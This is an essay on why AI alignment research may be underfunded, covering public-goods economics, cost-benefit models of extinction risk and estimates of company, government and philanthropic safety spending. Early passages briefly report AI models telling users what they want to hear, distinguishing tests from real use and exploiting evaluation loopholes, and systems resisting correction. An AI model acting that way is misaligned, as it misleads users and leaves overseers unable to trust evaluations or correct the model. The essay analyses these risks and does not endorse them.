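# Why AI alignment research may be underfunded: market externalities and bureaucratic incentives compared

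## The question and the economic ideas it rests on

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and the public intend, and on checking whether they do. Many people who follow the field think society spends too little on it. They disagree about why, and what would help depends on the answer.

One camp blames the profit motive. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that competition, profit and speed drive AI development and that these incentives work against safety. They warn that an economy that pursues endless growth would train its AI to pursue growth too. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a broader version of the point in 2021, when he said that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism. His remark appears in *Separating AI's Technological Problems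 from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security.

The other camp answers that a state developer, meaning a government body that builds advanced AI itself or through contractors, would neglect alignment too. Officials compete for budgets and promotions much as companies compete for customers. A minister who wants the most capable system before a rival country has it is also under pressure to hurry. If so, alignment might still be neglected after the laboratories were nationalised.

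### What alignment research is meant to prevent

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. A system can score well without having the aims its developers wanted. Flattery is a mild example of this mismatch. Schneier on Security argues that major models tell people what they want to hear because developers train them to please users. Catastrophic misalignment is the same kind of mismatch in a system capable enough to act on its own and resist correction. The resulting harm could be as severe as human extinction, and too large for any developer to compensate for.

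Experts differ widely on how likely that is. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which about two thirds of computer scientists thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, but 38% put the chance of catastrophic outcomes, such as extinction, at 10% or more. Testing does not settle the matter, because dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn of this risk because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

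### Costs and benefits that fall on outsiders

In *The Economics of Welfare*, the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou described how a person who provides a paid service to a customer can also help or harm third parties. The provider cannot charge the third parties who benefit, and those who are harmed cannot force the provider to compensate them. Economists now call such an effect an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a decision and does not appear in the decision-maker's accounts. For example, a factory owner pays for coal and labour, but the neighbours pay for the extra laundry, extra lighting and building damage caused by the smoke.

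Pigou counted spending to prevent smoke among his examples of uncompensated benefits. An owner who fits a cleaner chimney bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit from cleaner air. Alignment research looks similar. It also belongs to the category Pigou thought most important, scientific research, where discoveries often can't be patented or kept secret, and the reward soon passes from the inventor to the public.

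A company that pays for alignment research faces two externalities. Much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people, and much of what it learns will help its rivals. Fixing one externality may not fix the other. For example, a company that had to pay for every accident it caused would still have a reason to wait for others to do the research.

Most of the loss from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company that caused it, even if the company's owners were ruined too. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models roughly this situation. In the model, AI agents divert resources that firms meant for production, and the more they divert in total, the more likely a loss that hits all firms at once. Investors price their own exposure to that loss, but each takes its probability as given and so ignores the risk that their own investment adds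 for everyone else. This assumption fits a large number of small investors better than a few leading laboratories, any one of which might change the probability by itself. Even so, a laboratory guided by profit would count only its own share of the loss, which is tiny next to the total.

### Public goods and free riding

A public good is an extreme case of a benefit that spills over to people who didn't pay for it. It has two properties: one person can use it without leaving less for others, and nobody can shut anyone else out. If Bob pays for a streetlight, his neighbour Sally can see by it without leaving him less light, and he cannot stop her. Paul Samuelson built the modern theory on the first property in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added the second a few years later.

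The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates the problem of paying for such things with a radio station that costs 150 to set up and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth having, and if they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Sally pays, Bob gains 100 by keeping his money but only 25 by contributing. If she doesn't, he gains nothing by keeping his money and loses 50 by paying for the station alone. Bob is therefore better off not paying, whatever Sally does. The same is true for Sally, so the station is never set up. Each hopes to free ride, which means enjoying the good while the other pays for it.

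Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A company bears the cost of its safety measures but cannot capture all the benefit. They extend the point to countries, which can also benefit from safety that others pay for. However, the computers, money and skilled labor used in safety research are ordinary private goods, and only the resulting knowledge is close to a public good. Some safety techniques also make systems more capable, which gives companies and governments a motive to keep them secret.

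Critics of Samuelson's theory pointed out that most of what governments pay for, such as hospitals and highways, does not fit his definition of a public good. According to Hammond's history of the theory, *The Economist as Social Physician*, Samuelson agreed and replied that he had described one extreme and that most real cases are blends. Alignment research is also a blend, because a model that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell, so a company has some reason to pay for the part of the research that makes it reliable.

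### Where a private buyer stops

With bread, each person buys loaves until the next one is not worth its price to him, and total demand is the number of loaves. National defence, one of Samuelson's own examples, works differently. Everyone gets the same amount of it, so one has to add up the *values* that different people place on that amount. This gives what economists call the Samuelson condition. Society should keep producing a public good until the cost of one more unit equals the sum of what that unit is worth to everybody:

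MC = MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ

Here MC is the marginal cost, or the cost of one more unit, and MB₁ through MBₙ are the marginal benefits, or what that unit is worth to each of the n people. Another unit is worth producing only if the sum of these benefits exceeds its cost. Underinvestment in alignment research therefore means that one more dollar spent on it would produce more than one dollar of total benefit across everyone affected.

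A buyer who cares only about himself stops where marginal cost equals his own marginal benefit (MC = MB₁). The first units of research are usually worth more than later ones, so ignoring the benefits to others makes him stop sooner than he would if he counted them. In *A Theory of "Non-Market Failure"* (1978), Charles Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation, writes the efficiency condition for blended goods with one term for the buyer's own benefit and another for everybody else's. A pure public good is the limiting case in which the private term is zero.

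Suppose ten identical companies could each fund a series of alignment projects and would have to share the results. The figures in this example are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Project | Cost | Worth to one company | Worth to all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Second | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| Third | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Fourth | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Fifth | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |

The ten companies together would benefit most from four projects. A single company would pay for only two, because the third costs 10 and brings it 6. Once those two are funded, the other nine companies fund nothing, because the third project is worth only 6 to each of them as well. With more companies, more projects would be worth doing, but still only two would be done. The table also leaves out the benefit to the general public, which might well justify the fifth project and more.

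In practice, nobody has the table. Samuelson expected people to hide what a public good is worth to them in the hope that others would pay for it. He wrote in a 1954 article that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" (reproduced in Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind*, 2017). He did not think voting solved the problem, and Hammond finds no workable alternative in Samuelson's papers. A government that took over alignment research would also not know how much the research was worth to each person.

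### Acting for someone who cannot see

Citizens rely on other people to run ministries, just as most shareholders rely on others to run companies. This creates what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts for a principal who cannot fully observe the agent's effort or the result. A homeowner who hires a roofer, for example, cannot see the work under the tiles, and a month without a leak is little evidence of good work if the month was dry.

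Alignment research is hard to delegate under these conditions. Much of it aims to prevent an event that may never happen, so a year without incident doesn't show whether the researchers did excellent work or none at all. A company's board faces this problem when it judges its safety team, and governments face it at least as much. Wolf observed that the output of public agencies is so hard to measure that national accounts value it at what it cost to produce. Agencies also tend to have no competitor for comparison and no profit-and-loss statement.

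The closest thing to a market test he could find was an army's performance in war. He noticed that the better an army deters attack, the less seriously people take the risk of war, and the less that risk motivates good performance. A successful alignment programme could undermine its own support in the same way.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Much of the argument about capitalism and AI safety treats three separate claims as one: that alignment research gets too little money, that the market is the cause, and that public ownership would fix it. Alignment research could be underfunded for reasons other than the market, and even if the market is the cause, public ownership might not solve the problem.

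Spending could also fall short for a reason unrelated to markets, which is that people underestimate the risk. If companies and officials both put the chance of catastrophe at a tenth of its true value, a ministry would spend too little, and so would even a company that stood to bear the entire loss. Better information about the risk would remedy this kind of shortfall.

The case for blaming the market is plausible but mostly theoretical. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives reason to suspect that too little exploratory safety research gets done, because it has large upfront costs and its results spill over to others. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) treats many potential harms from AI as externalities, but it notes a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market and relies on economic theory and evidence from other fields.

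Economic theory does not always predict that competition reduces investment in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The supplier may underinvest in safety because it does not receive the full value of what it spends. Competition among the product firms, however, generally pushes them to invest *more* in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Tsoy considers toxicity, malicious use and misinformation, so the result offers only weak reassurance about catastrophic risks, but it is still a good reason not to assume that competition means neglecting safety.

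Pigou wrote that a market failure makes only a prima facie case for public intervention, because it is no use comparing real markets with the best arrangement economists can imagine in their studies. Real authorities, he pointed out, suffer from ignorance, pressure groups and corruption. An essay from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) therefore counts him among the founders of the critique usually aimed at his followers, that they assume a benevolent and all-knowing state. Wolf gave the argument its modern form. He argued that agencies develop private goals, which he called internalities, and that these can displace the public purpose. Pigou still thought that specially appointed boards with long terms could escape much of the electoral pressure, so a good deal depends on which public body would be the owner.

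Schneier on Security presents Apertus as a good example of publicly built AI. Swiss public institutions trained the model on licensed data, using public computers and hydropower. These choices have advantages for copyright and energy use, but they aren't evidence that a public developer would fund more alignment research.

The reply about states has a similar weakness. Showing that a ministry would neglect alignment makes a case against public ownership, but it does not show that companies spend enough on alignment or that their incentives are better than critics claim.

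A diagnosis therefore has to go in steps:

1. Estimate how much alignment research would be worth paying for.
2. Measure what companies, governments and donors spend now.
3. Trace who bears the losses and who gains from preventing them, under a company and under a state developer.
4. Check both accounts against what companies and governments have done, with AI and with other dangerous technologies.
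5. Choose a remedy that fits the failure.

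## Working out how much alignment research would be worth paying for

Saying that society spends too little on alignment research implies some idea of the right amount. Analysts usually estimate that amount by putting a money value on a small reduction in the risk of death and comparing it with the cost of achieving it. Governments do this when deciding whether a safer road junction or a tighter limit on air pollution is worth the expense.

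The figure they use is called the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. Nobody in the group has agreed to die for that sum. The figure only adds up what people will pay for small improvements in their own safety. The US Environmental Protection Agency and Department of Transportation use values of around $10 million or more, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

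If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to each American (0.001 × $10 million). There are about 340 million Americans, so it is worth $3.4 trillion to all of them, or roughly 12% of what the US economy produces in a year. The Samuelson condition for a public good requires adding up the value to each person in this way. The total leaves out people in other countries and everyone not yet born.

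On the same narrow count, a $1 billion research programme pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million. Because the required reduction is so small, the case for spending more can look easy to make.

This method has two limitations. Economists infer the value of a statistical life from small risks, and the method fails for large ones. It would value removing a 10% risk at $1 million per person, which most people could not pay. It also estimates what a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth, but not how much research it would take to achieve that reduction.

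### Jones's model

Jones, an economist at Stanford, built a model that includes this missing link. A typical person has an income y and splits it between ordinary consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk from AI. At the end of a period of about ten years, humanity either survives or goes extinct, and this happens only once. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) βV, where c + x = y

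The first term is the enjoyment of consumption now. In the second, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, which falls as spending rises, V is the value of the life still to come, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The best choice is the point at which a dollar of consumption and a dollar of risk reduction are worth the same:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) βV

Jones rearranges this into a product of three numbers. If s is the share of income spent on reducing risk, then s/(1 − s) equals the effectiveness of spending, times the risk, times the value of life relative to a year's consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the product is 1.8%.

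To go further he needs a curve that links spending to risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

The chance of extinction with no spending is δ₀, and spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it. N is the number of people paying, and α sets how quickly the removable risk shrinks as spending rises. Because α is hard to judge intuitively, he restates it as the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's gross domestic product (GDP) on the problem. His baseline assumes that the starting risk is 1%, that half of it is removable, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. It places no weight on future generations.

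| Case | Best spending (% of GDP per year) | Extinction risk left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Starting risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Starting risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
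| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| Baseline plus one future generation | 29.5 | 0.56 |

The best amount to spend is small if spending barely reduces the risk, and also if it is so effective that a small amount is enough. Jones gives an approximate condition for when the best amount is zero, ξ × T × WTP < 1, where ξ is the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years, and WTP is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, in years of income. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero.

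He also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP with no weight on future generations, although it was zero in 33.1% of the runs.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of a life that they start from. In the baseline, each person gives up 15.8% of income for ten years. Even if income is only the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year, that adds up to about $88,000. In return, the risk falls from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life, so the spending would not be worthwhile for anyone at that valuation.

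The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one. With both in the same units, the 3 in the baseline condition becomes 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero. The best amount also falls to zero in every row of the table except the last, where it falls from 29.5% to about 5%. The simulations have the same problem.

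With the units corrected, the published percentages are right only at a higher risk. Spending 15.8% of GDP is right if the chance of extinction without any spending is 10%, and 8.3% is right if it is 5%. In the survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. His claim that living people's own interests justify very large spending can therefore survive for a reader who agrees with those medians, but on his other assumptions it fails for a reader who puts the risk at 1%.

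His benchmark also covers all spending that reduces the danger, including defences against people who use AI to make weapons. Alignment research would be only part of that spending.

### When not building is the better choice

Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare building it with not building it. They consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the main decisions in the economy. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever if this AI is not built. Building it might raise growth to 30% a year, but might also lead to human extinction.

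The result depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion, θ. When θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit, so a rich enough future can make up for a very large risk. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3% a year, a planner acting for humanity would then accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction. When θ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and with the same growth and discount rates the planner would accept only a chance below about 1 in 100,000. Growiec and Prettner consider the second case the realistic one.

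On that more cautious setting, a planner who knew that AI would eventually cause extinction would build it only if the end were at least 379 years away. They also tried a danger that grows along with consumption, and their calculations found no version of it in which building was worthwhile. (A version with a small enough danger must exist, because they agree that perfectly safe AI is worth building.)

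Much of this caution comes from the starting level of consumption. The published figures fit a level about 47,000 times what a person needs to survive. If wellbeing has a maximum of 1, someone that rich is already at 0.99998, so even unlimited wealth could add almost nothing. If consumption instead starts at 50 times subsistence, the same equations give a tolerable risk of about 1%. That is a thousand times higher than the published level, but still far below the risk many AI researchers expect.

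Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption people would give up to make the technology safe. Even when θ is 1, people would give up 87.5% every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world invests far too little in alignment. But the 87.5% figure assumes the risk is certain to be removed, which no research budget can guarantee. The model has no equation linking spending to risk, so the conclusion also depends on the assumption that more spending would make the technology safer.

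### Ordinary cost-benefit rules

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should apply the cost-benefit test they already use, counting only the present generation. This case needs much less philosophy. Some people who worry about extinction appeal to the enormous number of future people who would never exist. Shulman and Thornley think this is a poor guide for a democracy, because many voters reject the premise and anyone who accepts it fully would have to impose extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in risk.

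They estimate the danger from the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years: a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of at least one such catastrophe, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and the world's population should stay below 9 billion over the coming decade. An American's chance of dying in one during the decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

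If a life is valued at $10 million, eliminating a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Many available measures would reduce the risk slightly at modest cost, so Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments should do much more, even if future generations count for nothing. Why governments don't already follow their own cost-benefit rule depends on the incentives of the officials who apply it.

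The argument is stronger for pandemics than for AI. A health ministry can price better protective equipment or prototype vaccines and reasonably estimate the lives they would save. Shulman and Thornley call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three. Ord's 10% per century is about 1% per decade, and a programme that removed even a hundredth of that would be worth about $340 billion to Americans. Nobody can say whether such a programme would cost $1 billion or $1 trillion, or whether any amount of money would be enough.

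### How much risk a dollar removes

The probability of catastrophe sets only an upper limit on what research can be worth. A 10% risk that no research can reduce justifies no research. Estimates of the probability differ widely, but the effect of a dollar of research is far more uncertain, because it could be anything from zero upwards. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk.

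The result depends heavily on a guess. Jones sets his curve by assuming how much risk a whole year's GDP would remove, and no one has evidence about that. The curve then implies that after half a year's GDP, around $14 trillion, another dollar still removes 71% as much risk as the first dollar did. Returns to research usually fall faster than that. If the first few projects are much better than the later ones, the first billions could easily be worth paying for even if spending several percent of GDP would be absurd. The break-even figure of 1 in 3.4 million per billion dollars doesn't depend on the curve, so it is a safer guide for budgets in the billions.

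Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows what changes when the assumed productivity changes. In Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a laboratory divides its computing power between customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The model covers an 18-month stretch that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At any moment the hazard, meaning the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes, is

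hazard = (state risk + step risk) × e^(−S)

State risk is the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, and it builds up month by month. Step risk is the danger of training a stronger model, and it depends on how far ability advances, however long that takes. As the stock of safety knowledge, S, grows, both risks shrink in the same proportion.

In Gan's model, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard when 5% of computing power goes to safety. He derived this number, which is central to the model, from forecasters' judgments rather than data. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of catastrophe at 75% at full speed and 40% under strict safety rules. Gan treated the strict rules as equivalent to a one-year pause and solved for the research productivity that would produce that drop.

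On these assumptions, taking computing power from customers to raise safety's share from 5% to 14.8% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early cuts it to 51%, with the same loss to customers. If the starting risk is 25%, the early programme cuts it to 14%. Returns diminish quickly, though. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

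In the other paper, Gan changes the productivity figure and asks what a regulator could still promise. The regulator wants to keep the hazard below about 5% a month and to delay progress by no more than a year.

- If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the baseline figure, no policy can keep both promises.
- At 0.69 times, the laboratory can keep both by putting all its computing power into safety for a year before it resumes development. Customers lose 13% of the services they would have had over five years.
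- At the full baseline figure, the cheapest policy of this kind costs customers only 4.1%.

Less than a doubling in the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured, is therefore enough to go from impossible to fairly cheap. These percentages describe one scenario based on one group's judgments, so they can't be used to set a budget. But they do suggest that measuring this productivity is worth a lot of money.

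### When delay buys more than research

Money is not the only thing that buys safety, because slowing down gives researchers more time. Gan writes the value of a short pause, per month, as

value = mA − w

Here m is the safety knowledge that a month adds, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model in use during a pause. At the start of the 18 months, A is large and w is tiny, so a one-month pause removes about 8% of the total hazard. The value of a pause falls the later it starts and turns negative after month 15.9, because by then the current model is dangerous to keep running and little hazard remains ahead for a pause to reduce. Later pauses can do better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons go out of date.

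Delay beats extra research spending most clearly when people learn about safety without using much dedicated computing power, for example by studying models already in use. Gan's baseline assumes that half of learning happens this way. If the share is nine tenths, extra computing power adds little knowledge, while slower development still gives the other learning more time. For the same reduction in hazard, slowing capability research by taking away some of its computing power then leaves customers better off than taking computing power from them directly. If most learning does happen this way, the size of the alignment budget matters less and the speed of development matters more.

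The case for slowing capability research reverses if safety research is weak. In the baseline, taking computing power from capability research reduces hazard by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers, because the slower pace gives knowledge time to build up. That advantage disappears if safety research is less than 16.3% as productive as in the baseline, since the extra months mostly add exposure to models that are already dangerous. If safety research achieves nothing, Gan finds that holding capability research to a small share of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

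A complete one-year pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, even if the research were useless. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. This assumes that going through those stages faster doesn't make each one more dangerous. If it does, the pause could add risk.

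## Measuring what is spent now

No official figure exists for global spending on alignment research. Companies do much of the work and don't report its funding separately, governments fold it into larger programmes, and the best totals for charities are partly guesses. Anyone who wants an estimate has to decide what to count, then build a total from grants, staff counts and shares of computing power.

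### What to count

Six kinds of work often go under the name of AI safety:

- training that makes a model helpful and polite enough to sell
- filters that stop people misusing it, for example to design a weapon
- security against theft of the model
- evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
- research on controlling systems more capable than any yet built

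A narrow definition of alignment research includes the last two, plus evaluations that look for aims the developers didn't intend. A broad definition includes all six, and usually policy research and training for new researchers as well. Filters and security may prevent a lot of harm, but they guard against bad people rather than a model with bad aims.

The first item, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the hardest to classify. In this method, people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the ones they prefer. It began as safety research. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of events and grants in the field from 2005 to June 2026, has 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. The dataset's author attributes the growth to the method becoming standard practice. Counting all of these papers as alignment research would therefore exaggerate the field's growth.

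Estimates for the same year can differ by a factor of more than four. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017. The genealogy lists $43.2 million for technical safety that year from Open Philanthropy alone. Most of this was a $30 million grant for OpenAI's general support, which the $9 million estimate cannot have included. Whether the grant counts as safety spending depends on how one classifies OpenAI's work in 2017.

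Computing power raises the same difficulty. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose counting any research that makes models even slightly more capable as capability work, even if it also makes them safer. A company that wanted to look careful would count the same research as safety work. The paper gives the example of an invented company that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research, 4% for other research and 4% for filters against misuse.

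| What is measured | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Grants made in 2023, from the genealogy | $24.6 million for technical safety | $43 million with governance added |
| OpenAI staff | About 25 on its long-term alignment team (2024) | About 200 on all safety teams (2026) |
| Computing power at Dean and Larsen's invented company | 4% on research that adds little capability | 8% with misuse filters added |

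The narrow counts still slightly overstate alignment research, because technical safety includes some work on ordinary reliability. The staff counts are also two years apart, so some of the difference between them may be growth.

### What companies disclose

The figure of 200 comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reports that he described the company's safety teams in May 2026, during the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The teams include people who do alignment research, build guardrails, run evaluations, write rules for model behavior and carry out investigations.

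If each of the 200 safety staff costs OpenAI $1 million a year (a round number chosen for illustration), together they cost $200 million. OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron and summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Safety staff would then be about 0.6% of that total, not counting the computing power they use.

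Anthropic gives a more direct measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which it released so that outsiders could follow the speed of AI development. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

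One week is a small sample. A large training run in that week would have lowered the safety share, and a pause between runs would have raised it. The 6% also leaves out the computers that serve customers. If research takes 68% of all computing power, as at Dean and Larsen's invented company, then 6% of research computing is about 4% of the total.

Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure overall effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Thirty people studying a small model can do useful work on very few chips, so the 6% could understate safety effort. But safety is a wider category than alignment, so the same figure could overstate alignment effort.

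A 6% share can still be a lot of money. If a developer spends $10 billion on research computing, 6% is $600 million, more than philanthropists gave to the whole field in 2025.

Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, came out in October 2026 and is more informative about capability spending than about alignment spending. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, takes her headline figure from the filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. These two readings of the filing differ by about $233 billion, far more than any estimate of what the world has ever spent on alignment.

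The filing is much less useful for measuring alignment spending. US accounting rules require a company to report what it spends on research and development, but not to break it down by purpose. An interpretability researcher's salary can go on the same line as the cost of a training run. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also thinks Anthropic used the document to play down how much it would pay for safety. The filing is meant for investors, so how it presents safety may reflect what Anthropic thinks they want to hear more than it reflects the company's budget.

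### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to 20%. The team got its computing power through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.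 OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

In April 2026 the *New Yorker* reported that the team got between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to four people who had worked on it or closely with it. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him that the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believe OpenAI kept the better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

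Most of these sources are anonymous, and some had reason to resent the company. But two investigations two years apart agree with each other and with the team's former leader, who spoke under his own name. The team almost certainly got far less than OpenAI had promised.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the two percentages may be shares of different totals. OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, while the 1% to 2% seems to be a share of everything the company had while the team existed, which was growing. If OpenAI's computing power doubled in that time, the promised amount would have been only 10% of the new total, and the team would have received between a tenth and a fifth of what it was promised. Without any growth, it would have received between a twentieth and a tenth.

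The schedule was vague too. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have supplied almost nothing until mid-2026 and still been on track.

The promise also did not specify which work would count, and a company could reach almost any percentage by counting loosely related work. Kolter has said that other teams now do some of the research. Altman told the *New Yorker*, as quoted by Tech Brew, that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

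Dean and Larsen describe how a developer could make a checkable promise. It would log every job its computers run and convert the hours into a common unit, so that an hour on an old chip counts for less than an hour on a new one. It would publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, and describe a random sample of the projects that it says don't add capability. An outside auditor would check the results.

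They think strict auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That is tolerable for their aim, which is to verify a slowdown that cuts capability research from about two thirds of computing power to a fifth. It may be too large an error for checking an alignment pledge, because the whole safety share Anthropic reports is also about 6%.

### What governments spend

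The genealogy lists $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute and $74 million for ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research. It also lists $36.5 million from Canada, $20 million from the US National Science Foundation and $19.7 million from Australia. These five add up to about $310 million, three quarters of it British. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were about $93 million a day, so the public money on this list would have covered a little over three days of them.

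The sums fit the broad definition better than the narrow one, and they are not annual budgets. The British institute tests models for dangerous uses as well as for misalignment, and in February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that year. The new names don't prove that the work changed, but they are a reason not to count either institute's whole budget as alignment spending.

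No total for the European Union separates spending on alignment from spending on general trustworthy AI research or on enforcing AI law. For China, no reliable number exists under either definition. Military and intelligence agencies everywhere keep most of their AI budgets secret, which matters for any claim about how a state developer would behave.

The genealogy is probably wrong to conclude that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The chart that shows government money in the lead counts only itemised grants and leaves out donors' annual totals. Those grants come to about $335 million from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026. According to a separate count of philanthropy, one donor gave more than that in 2025 alone.

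### What philanthropists give

That count is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. These are its largest funders, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
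| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |

Including the smaller funds, the totals are roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The overview of AI safety funding cites an estimate that donors in the effective altruism movement, who include several of the funders in the table, gave about $40 million in 2019. Giving has grown greatly since then, even allowing for differences in coverage.

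The 2026 figures are much less reliable than those for 2025. Longview's is double what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's is a guess based on $130 million of grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all its causes. The programme counted here also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Some money appears twice because one funder passed it to another, but the Coefficient Giving figure for 2025 leaves out grants it did not make public.

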